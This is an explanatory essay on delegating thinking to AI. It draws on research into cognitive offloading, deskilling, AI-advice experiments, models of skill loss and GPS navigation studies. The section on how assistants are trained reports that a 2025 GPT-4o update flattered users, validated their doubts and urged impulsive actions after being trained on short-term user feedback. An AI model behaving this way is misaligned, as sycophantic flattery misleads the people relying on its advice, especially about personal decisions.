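# Delegating Thinking to AI: When Losing a Skill Becomes Losing Control of One's Own Choices

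## The question and the terms it needs

Delegating thinking to AI means giving an AI system mental work that a person would otherwise do, from adding up a bill to deciding how to live. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have raised two worries about it. The first is that people tend to get worse at a skill when they stop practising it. The second is that people who let a machine decide what is good, or what to want, may lose control of choices that ought to be their own.

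A woman visiting a friend who has moved types the new address into her phone and follows the GPS directions there without thinking about the route. A man who has been unhappy with his partner for some months describes the relationship to an AI assistant and asks whether he should leave. The assistant answers yes and gives reasons, and he leaves.

Both let a machine do some thinking for them, got a usable result, and will probably reach for the phone a little sooner next time. The man's case looks more troubling, but the reason is harder to state than it seems. What, if anything, has he lost that the woman has not?

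He may have lost nothing. People took such questions to friends, priests and newspaper columnists long before they had computers, and someone who gets good advice and follows it is not obviously worse off. He may also have lost some practice, as the woman did. Working out what to do about a relationship might be a skill that fades in the same way as map reading. Or he may have lost something that is not a skill. Researchers have begun to coin terms for what might go wrong in cases like his. Shaw and Nave, for example, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) applies "situational disempowerment" to people who, in a given situation, have false beliefs, or make value judgments or act in ways that do not fit their own values.

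The two cases would be more alike if the man had already made up his mind and only wanted help with the wording, or if the woman had asked her phone where to spend the day as well as how to get there.

The man's question is plausible. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, used nearly the same one as an example in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025). It wrote that when someone asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should help them think it through by asking questions and laying out pros and cons, and should not give an answer. This is one company's stated intention, and a list of pros and cons can still favor one answer.

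### Offloading, skill and deskilling

Both people were doing what psychologists call cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert's review *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) defines it as physical action that changes how much information processing a task requires, so as to reduce the demand on the mind. Their examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. When tools are involved, offloading means using something outside one's head to reduce the mental work of a task, so the term covers a shopping list, the GPS directions and the question about the partner. It does not imply that the offloading was wise or unwise, and it applies both to remembering to buy milk and to questions about a marriage, so on its own it does not separate the woman's case from the man's.

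Merriam-Webster's *Skill* entry defines skill as "ability that comes from training or practice". Parallel parking, for example, is a skill that most drivers can learn with enough attempts. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue that because people acquire skills by practising, handing the practice to an AI will almost certainly interfere with acquiring them.

Deskilling is the decline of a skill a person already had, through lack of practice. Natali (2025), writing about AI in healthcare, lists skill erosion, skill decay and skill fade as other names for it, and distinguishes it from "upskilling inhibition", in which reliance on the tool removes the chance to build a skill, a concern mainly for trainees. For example, suppose a driver used to cross her city from memory but, after ten years of using GPS, gets lost three streets from home. Her nephew, who learned to drive with GPS, gets lost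 at the same corner. The aunt has lost a skill that her nephew never built. To tell the two cases apart, an observer would have to know what the aunt could do ten years earlier.

Unaided performance is how well a person does a task without the tool. With her phone working, the aunt may reach unfamiliar addresses faster than she ever did before, but if the battery dies she may be slower than she was at twenty-five. Aided and unaided performance can move in opposite directions, so a good result with the tool is poor evidence of a good result without it. How much a poor unaided result matters depends partly on how often the tool is unavailable.

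### Preferences, values and value judgments

It also helps to distinguish what a person happens to want from what they consider important, because none of those terms describes what the man was deciding about.

A preference here means a liking for one thing over another in a particular case, such as tea over coffee this afternoon or the aisle seat on this flight. A value is a lasting principle by which a person judges many situations. In the standard account, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) gives values six features. They are beliefs tied to feelings. They concern goals that a person finds desirable, and they reach beyond any specific action or situation. People use them as standards for judging actions, policies, other people and events. Each person ranks their values, and the ranking guides action, since almost any choice serves one value and works somewhat against another.

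In a document on measuring human values, the European Social Survey (2023) uses honesty to show how widely a value can apply. Honesty may matter at work or in school, in sports, business and politics, and with family, friends or strangers. Someone who dislikes lying to her manager and also feels bad about cheating at cards holds honesty as a value. Values also involve strong feelings. According to the same document, people who value independence become agitated when something threatens it and despair when they cannot protect it, whereas few people feel that strongly about a preference such as an aisle seat.

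Schwartz contrasts values with norms and attitudes, which usually attach to specific actions, objects or situations. The contrast with "shallow preferences" comes from Sharma and colleagues, who adopted Schwartz's idea for the study of AI. The boundary between values and preferences is not sharp. A liking for quiet evenings could be a passing preference or a sign of how much a person values security.

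Schwartz writes that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of them when an action they are considering has conflicting implications for values they cherish. The theory arranges ten broad values in a circle, with conflicting values on opposite sides. Self-direction and stimulation, for instance, lie across from security, conformity and tradition. The man's decision about whether to leave his partner very likely involves such a conflict. On this account, he would ordinarily find out what he cares about, and in what order, during the weeks when he cannot decide. A conversation with an assistant could cut that process short, or help it along if the conversation drew out considerations he had been avoiding.

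A value judgment is a judgment about what is good, right or worth choosing, as opposed to a judgment of fact. "The flat is forty minutes from the office" is a judgment of fact, and "forty minutes is too far" is a value judgment. The man's question involves both. What it would cost him to rent alone and whether couples in his position often recover are matters of fact, and the assistant may well have better information about them than he does. Whether a kind but dull relationship is enough for him is a value judgment. A reply of "leave" doesn't separate the facts from the value judgment.

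GPS directions also involve some value judgment. An app needs a standard for the best route, usually speed, and a driver who prefers to go by the sea has to change the setting. But the woman can see that standard and overrule it in a few seconds.

### Two old complaints

The fear that a device will weaken the mind is at least as old as Plato. In the *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC (available in English from Perseus, a digital library at Tufts University), Socrates tells of an Egyptian god, Theuth, who invented arithmetic, astronomy, dice and, most important, writing. Theuth promises Thamus, the king of Egypt, that writing will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that the inventor of an art is not the best judge of how it will affect its users. He says Theuth has discovered an elixir "not of memory, but of reminding", and expects writing to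 make people forgetful because those who learn it "will not practice their memory" and will trust in marks outside themselves.

This is the argument about deskilling, that a skill fades because people stop using it. Thamus adds that pupils will read many things without instruction and seem wise when they are not, which is a complaint about false confidence. Socrates himself objects that a reader who questions a written text only ever gets the same answer. His objection does not apply to an AI assistant, which responds to follow-up questions at any length, but the point about practice does. Socrates still allows a wise man to write reminders for the forgetfulness of old age, which Risko and Gilbert would recognise as offloading.

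Immanuel Kant described a different loss in *What is Enlightenment?* (1784), which he called tutelage, the inability to use one's own understanding without direction from another. He thought people bring it on themselves when they have enough reason but lack the courage to use it. Tutelage is very comfortable, Kant writes, because "I need not think, if I can only pay." A person can rely on "a book which understands for me", "a pastor who has a conscience for me" and a physician to decide what they eat.

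Thamus fears the loss of a skill, while Kant fears the loss of judgment, and a person can suffer either without the other. A scribe with a hopeless memory may have firm views of his own about justice, and a parishioner who knows the scriptures by heart may leave every question of conscience to his pastor. Both Thamus and Kant blame the loss on lack of practice. Kant says that a person under tutelage becomes really incapable of using his reason because no one has ever let him try, and he compares this to learning to walk, which takes a few falls.

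*What is Enlightenment?* leaves open what it means to let someone else think for you. *Kant on Enlightenment*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Kant*, finds two versions in Kant's images of small children. In the first, a person takes over a pastor's conclusions without really thinking about the matter, as a toddler in a baby walker moves without really walking. In the second, an adult can reason well while another person guides the reasoning, as a child in leading strings walks while a guardian steers. The man with the assistant may have read the word "leave" and stopped there, as in the first version, or reasoned carefully from whatever considerations the reply listed, as in the second.

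The same chapter argues that Kant is too harsh on the use of experts, since people have good reason to consult dieticians and the division of labour is efficient. It finds the pastor a much better example than the physician, because there does seem to be some truth in the idea that nobody should hand over the work of conscience. Kant drew no such distinction and listed book, pastor and physician together. In a later work he mocked a scholar who, buried in his books, answered a servant's screams about a fire in the house by saying that such things were his wife's concern.

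### What an AI assistant is, and how many people use one

A general AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, that answers questions in ordinary language on almost any subject, from travel routes to marriage. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model, the part that learns from data, from the finished system, which adds features such as a chat window, web access and filters. Developers first train the model on a very large number of examples, mostly from the internet, and then refine it. One method of refinement, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards outputs that match people's preferences and penalises those that do not.

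OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training steps. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them against a set of reward signals, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with several other changes. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI explained that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

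OpenAI has since changed how it uses such feedback, and developers now also train models on much else, including material generated from written specifications of how a model should behave. But human feedback still plays a central part, according to Sharma and colleagues, and most collections of it record short-term preferences. This hardly matters for a question about a route, because the driver soon finds out whether she has arrived. The man can press thumbs-up within a minute of reading the reply, but he may not know for a year, if ever, whether leaving was right.

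OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. That figure excludes people who use only other companies' assistants. Most of these users' questions are surely nothing like the man's, but if one user in a thousand asked something like it in a given week, that would be 1.2 million people. OpenAI had already said in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier.

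Technical research on AI has paid little attention to either kind of loss. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading AI conferences for words related to threats to users' thinking and mental health. They found 10 papers among about 18,000 for 2025, and none on deskilling. A keyword search misses work that uses other vocabulary, but this one is unlikely to have missed much.

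## Delegating a task versus surrendering the judgment

A person can hand over some parts of a decision and keep the rest. The parts are noticing that there is a choice to make, setting a goal, listing the options, weighing them, choosing one, carrying it out, and checking afterwards whether it worked. People rarely go through these in order. A woman looking for a flat may realise only at the fourth viewing that she wants a garden. Still, the list makes it easier to compare the woman who followed GPS directions with the man who asked an assistant whether to leave his partner. The table also includes a man who has already decided to leave and only wants help with the message.

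| Part of the decision | Following GPS to a friend's address | Asking an AI to word a break-up message | Asking an AI whether to leave, and doing what it says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the choice | Person | Person | Person |
| Setting the goal | Person | Person | AI, unless he states one |
| Listing options | App | AI | AI |
| Weighing them | App, by a setting she can change | Person | AI |
| Choosing | App, unless she overrules it | Person | AI |
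| Carrying out | Person | Person | Person |
| Checking | Person | Person | Person, if he has a standard to check by |

The man in the last column still packs the boxes and finds somewhere to live. He has handed over almost none of the hours of work, so the amount of work a person delegates is a poor guide to how much of the decision they have delegated.

Delegation means handing over a task while keeping the goal, the standard for judging the result, and the power to take the task back. In wholesale outsourcing, the person hands over the goal and the standard too. The woman is delegating, because she picked the destination, will know whether she has arrived, and can switch the phone off. The man may have done either, depending on what he typed. If he wrote that he wants children within three years, that his partner does not, and that he would leave if she was unlikely to change her mind,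 he supplied the standard and the assistant applied it. If he wrote that he felt flat and asked what to do, any definite answer had to rest on a view, not his own, of what a relationship should give a person.

To take the task back, the woman needs not only permission but also the ability to notice that something has gone wrong and to find the way herself or ask someone. A wrong house number is easy to notice. A bad result is harder to notice for someone who has handed over the standard for judging it, because he would need that standard to see that the result was bad.

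Wholesale outsourcing can be careful and wise. A novice may think for a year before vowing obedience to an abbot, and a music student may adopt her teacher's taste until she has her own. Cognitive surrender means adopting an answer with little scrutiny, so the novice who thought for a year has not surrendered. Someone who copies a wrong sum from a chatbot without checking it has surrendered, although he has not outsourced wholesale, since he still wanted the right total.

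### When it is reasonable to hand a decision over

The standard treatment of this question is *Second-Order Decisions* (1998), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. It catalogues the strategies people adopt in advance to avoid ordinary decisions or make them easier. A person can follow a rule (never borrow money), keep to a routine, take small reversible steps, flip a coin, or delegate to somebody else. Choosing among such strategies is a second-order decision. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit argue, roughly, that rational people try to minimise the sum of the cost of deciding and the cost of error. The cost of deciding includes time and money, but also anxiety, boredom, guilt and the regret a person expects to feel later.

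On this account, delegation makes sense when a trustworthy delegate is available and deciding for oneself is burdensome or likely to go wrong. The delegate may know more, or may lack a bias or weakness that the delegator has. One example is a dieting teenager who lets a best friend decide when dessert is allowed. The delegator can give up more or less control, from asking for advice to giving a trustee full authority. A delegate may also behave better knowing that the arrangement can end at any time.

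They also describe cases where delegation is a mistake. A parent who leaves a child's alcohol problem entirely to the other parent is abdicating a responsibility, however competent the other parent is. Legislators who rely on experts to make value judgments about environmental protection may create a legitimacy problem.

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit class delegation as easy for the person who delegates and burdensome for the delegate, who has to do the thinking. With an AI assistant, that burden nearly disappears, at least from the user's point of view. The man doesn't have to ring a friend at midnight and then owe the friend a favour. Reluctance to burden others probably used to limit how often people delegated questions like his. He could also have taken a small step, such as spending a month apart from his partner, much as a woman in one of Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's examples lives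 with a man before deciding whether to marry him.

### A rule with numbers, and where it stops working

The costs and benefits fit into one line:

Delegate when (gain in accuracy × stakes) + time saved > cost of checking + cost of lost skill.

In an example with invented numbers, a freelance illustrator has to work out which expenses are tax-deductible. She gets this right 80% of the time alone, and 95% of the time when she uses an AI and checks its answer. A mistake costs her $400, so the gain in accuracy is worth 0.15 × $400 = $60. She also saves an hour, which she values at $25. Checking costs her $10, and she puts the loss of practice at $15, because next year she will be a bit slower without help. The benefits come to $85 and the costs to $25, so she should delegate.

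A trainee accountant facing the same form should probably do it himself, because he will be doing such forms for clients for years. If missing the practice costs him $200, delegating costs him $210 in total, against the same $85.

Loss of skill is the easiest factor to misjudge, because delegating a task once causes almost none. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit discuss similar choices, such as smoking one more cigarette, where each choice looks reasonable on its own but the harm adds up. Their remedy is a rule adopted in advance, such as smoking only after dinner. The illustrator could likewise decide to do every fourth return unaided.

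A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as "accuracy". Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit define errors as suboptimal outcomes, "whatever the criteria for deciding optimality", so the criteria have to come from elsewhere. The illustrator gets hers from tax law. The man also has a standard if he wants to know whether he would be content in five years. The rule then applies in principle, though he would struggle to estimate the numbers.

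If a person asks an AI assistant for an answer and also lets it decide what counts as a good outcome, the answer will always be right by that standard, so relying on it can never make them less accurate. The same would be true if they took the standard from a pastor, a horoscope or an opinionated friend. Because this calculation favours every possible adviser, it can't help them decide whether to hand over the standard.

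He could appeal to a higher standard. A woman who cares about fairness but knows nothing about pensions may let a mediator say what a fair split would be, and judge the mediator by whether the process seems fair to her. The rule then works again, because she still has a standard to judge by. But this only moves the problem up a level, and at the highest level she needs a standard of her own.

### How people treat an AI's answers

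The rule assumes that people check. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested this assumption in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people. Participants worked on seven puzzles designed to suggest a wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

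Participants with AI access had a GPT-4o chat window beside each puzzle that they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the assistant randomly give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, always with a short explanation. The table shows the share of puzzles that participants solved. The AI columns include puzzles on which they never opened the chat.

| Experiment | No AI | AI gives right answers | AI gives wrong answers |
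|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 359 people | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Online, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Online, with rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the laboratory, people opened the chat on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed the assistant's right answers 93% of the time and its wrong ones 80% of the time. People with the assistant rated their confidence at an average of 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to face more wrong answers were not detectably less confident.

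The 80% figure probably overstates surrender. The wrong answer was the tempting one, and people working alone missed more than half the puzzles, so some of those who agreed with the assistant would have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence because it compares people who had no assistant with people who could consult a faulty one. But the lower figure includes puzzles on which people didn't open the chat. If they did about as well on those as people without an assistant, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where they opened it.

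Shaw and Nave also sorted the cases in which someone consulted the assistant and it gave a wrong answer. They counted following that answer as cognitive surrender (73% of cases) and rejecting it and solving the puzzle as offloading (20%). In the remaining 7%, people rejected the answer but still got the puzzle wrong. They inferred how people reasoned from the answers they typed, so a participant who worked through the puzzle carefully and reached the same wrong answer as the assistant counts as having surrendered.

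Another experiment, with 485 people, gave about half of them 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit cut accuracy without AI from 47% to 33%. Among people who used the chat at least twice, it cut accuracy from 80% to 71% when the assistant was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. Hurried people were therefore far more accurate with good advice than without AI, and far less accurate with bad advice.

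The last two rows of the table come from an experiment with 450 people. Roughly half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the comparison group. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they became more discerning rather than just more distrustful of the assistant. Even so, they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the assistant was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no assistant. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and feedback together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

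All of these puzzles have correct answers. A participant who wrote "ten cents" would have conceded the mistake as soon as someone showed him the sum, because he still accepted the standard by which ten cents is wrong. He had handed over the weighing and most of the checking. The experiments therefore show people surrendering their reasoning, but not whether they surrender their values in the same way. Shaw and Nave list moral judgment among the tasks researchers should try next. Conversations in which people ask an AI for value judgments provide separate evidence.

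### Declining to answer

People who notice that they don't know enough can decline to answer, a choice that comes before weighing any options. Shaw and Nave did not measure this choice, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied it in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, using five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers picked details that hardly appear in online text, so the language model they used was almost always wrong.

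Without AI, participants declined 36% of the questions in the first experiment and 44% in a replication. When they could ask the AI, those figures fell to 6% and 3%.

Paying people for accuracy made little difference. In a version with 812 people, some participants earned ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Those with AI access declined only 2% of the questions and were right 17% of the time, so they lost an average of six or seven cents per question, though declining would have cost them nothing. The comparable group without AI declined 21% and was right 33% of the time. Average confidence was about 74 out of 100 with AI access and 38 without it.

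Marcoccia and colleagues then reminded participants of the stakes before every question. This raised the share of questions they declined from 2% to 8% with AI and from 32% to 41% without it. The researchers had predicted that AI access would weaken the effect of the money on declining, but they found no sign that it did. In a final version, the advice appeared on the screen unasked, as AI summaries do in search engines. Participants declined 1% of the questions without stakes and 7% with them, so AI advice can make people less likely to decline even when they don't seek it out.

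The study deliberately used a bad tool, which was meant to rule out the objection that participants were sensibly relying on a good one. I think that goes too far in one respect, because participants did not know that the researchers had chosen the questions to make the tool fail.

Most people have found such assistants reliable on ordinary questions, so a definite answer gives them some reason to stop saying "I don't know". In the experiments, though, people rarely asked whether this was the kind of question an AI could answer.

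### How delegation can turn into surrender

People can surrender a judgment gradually, without deciding to. Suppose a manager writes yearly reviews of her staff. At first she writes each review herself and asks an AI assistant to improve the wording. The next year she gives it her notes and edits its draft. By the third year she reads the draft, finds it sensible and sends it. Each step saves time and seems to work. But the drafts reflect a view of what good work is, and by the third year she no longer compares that view with her own.

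The suspected mechanism is a loop in which good advice raises trust, trust leads people to practise less, and less practice makes the advice more attractive. The last step follows from the delegation rule. If the illustrator's unaided accuracy slips from 80% to 60% while her accuracy with the AI stays at 95%, the gain from delegating rises from $60 to $140. Losing the skill also makes her worse at checking the AI's advice.

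Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, put a loop of this kind into two equations. Let s be a person's skill and a the AI's skill, both between 0 and 1, and let p be the share of tasks the person delegates. In slightly changed notation, the rates of change are:

ds/dt = s(1 − s) × ((1 − p)(1 − s) − d × p × s)

dp/dt = k × p(1 − p) × ((1 − s)² − (1 − a)²)

In the first equation, a person's skill grows through the tasks she still does and decays through the ones she delegates, and d sets the strength of the decay. In the second, she delegates more when the AI's expected error is smaller than her own and less when it is larger, and k sets how quickly she adjusts. The factors s(1 − s) and p(1 − p) keep s and p between 0 and 1. Trust has no separate variable and enters only through p.

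If the delegated share p never changed, skill would settle at a single level. With d = 2, someone who always delegated a third of her tasks would end up at a skill of 0.5. Once p responds to results, the system has two stable end states, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. Which one a person reaches depends on her starting skill and delegated share. For an AI with a skill of 0.5, the boundary between the two outcomes passes through a skill of 0.5 and a delegated share of one third. A person who starts at that skill and delegates slightly more than a third drifts towards delegating everything, while one who delegates slightly less recovers.

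The better the AI, the less a person can delegate at the start and still recover. With an AI whose skill is 0.8, a person whose own skill is also 0.8 must start with a delegated share below one ninth to recover. Less skilled people must start lower still, including someone with a skill of 0.5. Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a person who starts out less skilled than the AI always eventually performs worse, temporarily or permanently, than she would have without it, even if the AI helped at first.

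That last result assumes that a person who keeps practising eventually approaches perfect performance and that the AI never does. If AI will always be better than any human at a task, the prediction of worse results with the tool does not follow, though the prediction about unaided skill still might. Huang and Vishnoi present the model as describing qualitative behavior and did not calibrate it to people.

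In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) built a similar model and predict a sudden collapse of skill when AI reaches about 85% of human capability. In their simulations, average skill falls from 0.59 at that level to 0.16 at 90%. The support for this is weak. They set a separate rate of forgetting for each of four fields, using one observed decline per field. A single adjustable rate can match any single decline, and they concede that these fits have zero degrees of freedom. They also fitted school test scores from 15 countries, but they took internet adoption as given, so this fit does not test whether falling skill leads people to delegate more.

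### A model of reasoning and knowledge

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, work at a more general level. They follow fluid intelligence F, the ability to reason about new problems, and crystallized intelligence K, the knowledge a person has built up. M stands for machine capability. In simplified notation:

dF/dt = m₁ + (b₁ + w₁H)F + (c₁ + w₂H)K

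dK/dt = m₂ + (b₂ + w₃H)K + (c₂ + w₄H)F

ε × dM/dt = M(1 − M/Mmax), where Mmax = k₀ + k₁F + k₂K

Each m is a constant input. The b terms describe how each ability fades, and the c terms describe how each supports the other. AI acts through the w terms, which can be positive or negative. R is the ratio of machine capability to a combined human score, and H = R⁴/(R⁴ + 1) rises from 0 towards 1 as R increases. Because ε is small, machines change much faster than people. k₀ is the part of machine capability that does not depend on human ability.

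The predictions depend on the signs and sizes of the w terms. Suppose AI makes reasoning fade faster by a proportion n and strengthens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge by a proportion g. If g is smaller than n, knowledge and reasoning both end up lower than they would without AI. If g is between n and about 1.89n, knowledge rises and reasoning falls. If g is higher than that, both rise. If AI instead weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge enough, people recover more and more slowly from disturbances as k₀ approaches a threshold, and the stable state disappears once k₀ passes it. Another combination, in which knowledge begins to hinder reasoning, produces cycles of about 31 years.

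Jolakoski and colleagues chose the w values to explore what could happen rather than estimating them from data. The model also has no variable for trust or for how much a person uses AI, so two people with the same scores have the same future in it, even if one asks an assistant everything and the other never uses one. It therefore models what AI might do to thinking in general, but it cannot show how delegating a task gradually becomes surrendering the judgment.

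### Which parts of the loop have support

Good advice plausibly builds trust, but there is little evidence for this. Shaw and Nave found that people with more trust in AI followed wrong answers more often, but they measured trust only once, after the puzzles, and leave open whether it grows with experience. In their study, people who received rewards and feedback overruled the assistant more, which suggests that seeing its errors can reduce reliance, but the manager gets no such feedback on her reviews.

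There is better evidence that people practise less. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million records spanning ten years from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which the student has to manipulate on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. Fifth-graders showed no detectable change in this relative time. In a separate placement test, response times showed a similar but smaller shift when students worked unsupervised, and no shift when they were supervised.

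On supervised questions that tested retention, students' odds of solving word problems correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems, with a wide margin of uncertainty (2% to 44%). Rismanchian and colleagues inferred AI use from these patterns rather than observing it. Their result may also reflect students who never learned the skill, rather than students who lost it.

The idea that lost practice then makes advice more attractive is mostly conjecture. In Shaw and Nave's laboratory experiment, people who scored lower on a short intelligence test followed wrong advice more often. This fits the idea that people rely on AI where they are weak, but lack of practice had not caused the low scores. To test the whole loop, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, record what share of tasks they delegate, and occasionally give them a task to do alone. Huang and Vishnoi describe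 a test of this kind, in which people who start on opposite sides of the estimated boundary should diverge over time.

Even a successful test would only cover tasks that somebody can grade. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, an outside evaluator scores every piece of work, and the person adjusts to the scores. The manager has only herself to evaluate her work, and her idea of good work may itself be changing. Her standard might fade with disuse, as a skill does, or it might survive years of neglect and return the first time she reads a draft with praise for someone she knows is lazy.

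## Losing a skill while gaining a tool

It would be hard to measure whether the manager's standard of good work had faded. Skills are easier to study because a researcher can take the tool away and count mistakes. Navigation is a good first example because people have relied on instruments for it for centuries and have had time to notice what they lost.

### From the stars to satellites

Polynesian sailors crossed the open Pacific without instruments, partly by knowing where particular stars rise and set. The sextant, which measures the angle between the horizon and the sun or a star, later gave sailors a much more exact position, but they still had to pick the right star, take a steady reading and do the arithmetic. A GPS receiver works out its position from satellite signals, and its user doesn't need to know anything about the sky. O'Connor makes the same distinction in *GPS gives directions,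 but what does it take away?*, an excerpt from a 2019 book. Maps, compasses and sextants took over part of the navigator's work, but people still had to pay attention to their surroundings to use them.

The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation (finding a position from the sun and stars) in 2006 and resumed in the summer of 2015. In *Charting a New Course*, the Navy's announcement of the change, Arneson (2015) mentions cyber threats but considers ordinary problems such as electrical failures and satellite malfunctions more likely.

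The Academy brought back only three hours of celestial navigation, taught to third-year students within a broader navigation course. Ocean Navigator, a sailing magazine, complained that the syllabus leaves out the core work of celestial navigators. The Associated Press' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* adds that the full course had ended nearly two decades earlier, so the lessons dropped in 2006 were probably just what remained of it. Nearly 600 students a year learn more by training on small vessels in the summer, and according to Arneson they come away with a practical understanding of the method.

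Celestial navigation has become a reserve skill, which hardly anyone needs day to day but an institution keeps alive in case the tool fails. Three hours in a classroom probably won't teach anyone to find a ship's position in the mid-Atlantic, but they may be enough to keep the textbook in print and a few teachers in practice, which would make it much easier to train more people later.

### Does GPS weaken memory for places?

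In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) studied 50 people in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, who drove at least four days a week. They estimated the drivers' lifetime hours of GPS use from their own accounts, then had them navigate two virtual mazes without GPS.

In one maze, twelve paths led away from a central platform, with mountains, trees and pyramids in the background. Participants saw two neighbouring paths at a time, one of which led to an object. They could learn the right paths by their position in the landscape ("a bit to the right of the pyramids") or by a move ("when I see the pyramids, go left"). Both methods worked until the researchers paired the paths differently. A path that had been on the left could now be on the right, so people who had memorised only the moves went wrong. Learning positions depends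 on the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Learning moves is closer to following GPS instructions.

Drivers with more hours of GPS use did somewhat worse on the first test with regrouped paths (r = −0.22). In the other maze they drew poorer maps (r = −0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks (r = −0.26). The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and −0.22 means that GPS use accounts for about 5% of the variation between people. Lifetime GPS use correlated significantly with five of the eleven measures. Dahmani and Bohbot used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance than the usual two-tailed tests.

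People with a poor sense of direction might simply use GPS more. To rule this out, Dahmani and Bohbot asked the drivers to rate their own sense of direction, and found no link between the ratings and hours of GPS use. This finding would be more convincing if the ratings had matched actual skill, but in one maze they had no link with performance. In the other, people who rated themselves highly learned the paths faster but did worse once the paths were regrouped.

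About three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot invited all 50 drivers back, and 13 came. They had not planned this follow-up, and many of the others had moved away or could not be reached. Among the 13, those who had used GPS more in the meantime declined more on the second regrouped test (r = −0.68) and in map drawing (r = −0.52). The 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from −0.10 to −0.91, so the true link could be anywhere from negligible to nearly perfect. At the first visit, GPS use was linked to scores on the first regrouped test but not the second, while in the follow-up it was linked to decline on the second but not the first. With only 13 people, one or two unusual drivers can produce results like these.

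A 2024 review by Miola, Muffato and colleagues, *GPS use and navigation ability*, found 23 relevant studies and combined the results of 18. People who used GPS more tended to have slightly poorer knowledge of their surroundings (r = −0.18) and a poorer self-reported sense of direction (r = −0.25). GPS use had no significant link with wayfinding, the ability to plan or retrace a route (r = 0.07, with a range from −0.28 to 0.41). In the experiments on knowledge of the surroundings, GPS users did better than the comparison group in two, worse in two, and no differently in two. All five studies of self-reported GPS use found a negative link. Miola and colleagues judged 69% of the studies to have a moderate to high risk of bias.

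The link could arise because people who depend on GPS do not practise navigating, as *How is GPS used?* discusses. It could also arise because people who navigate badly, or think they do, are more likely to use GPS. In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, older people who used GPS more rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective navigation tests, which fits the idea that confidence matters. They had also learned to find their way long before GPS became common, which may have protected their ability.

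A driver who follows GPS directions probably learns less about the streets along the way. There is much less evidence that doing this for years weakens her ability to learn any new place.

### When GPS costs more than a skill

Hunters from Igloolik, a small Inuit settlement in the Canadian Arctic, travel long distances over land and sea ice. The anthropologist Claudio Aporta saw GPS arrive there while studying how they find their way. *Satellite Culture* (Aporta and Higgs, 2005) is the best-known account. An earlier version is a chapter of Aporta's thesis, *Old Routes, New Trails* (2003).

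According to the thesis, most hunters traditionally used neither maps nor compasses. They kept their bearings by the wind, the stars, the tides, the behaviour of animals and, above all, snowdrifts that the prevailing wind shapes to point west-northwest. Older hunters taught this informally, asking a boy where certain places lay when they stopped for tea. The Inuktitut word *aangaittuq* describes someone who never loses their bearings, and implies complete awareness of one's surroundings, including the weather, the ice and the animals.

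About forty hunters owned GPS receivers in 1998, and more than half of them were using them or learning to. GPS was especially useful in fog, when even experienced hunters might otherwise have to stop and wait. It also saved expensive fuel on walrus hunts, because boats out of sight of land could head straight back to camp. Older people who had grown up on the land generally didn't use it. Experienced hunters used it as a supplement, and younger ones relied on it more.

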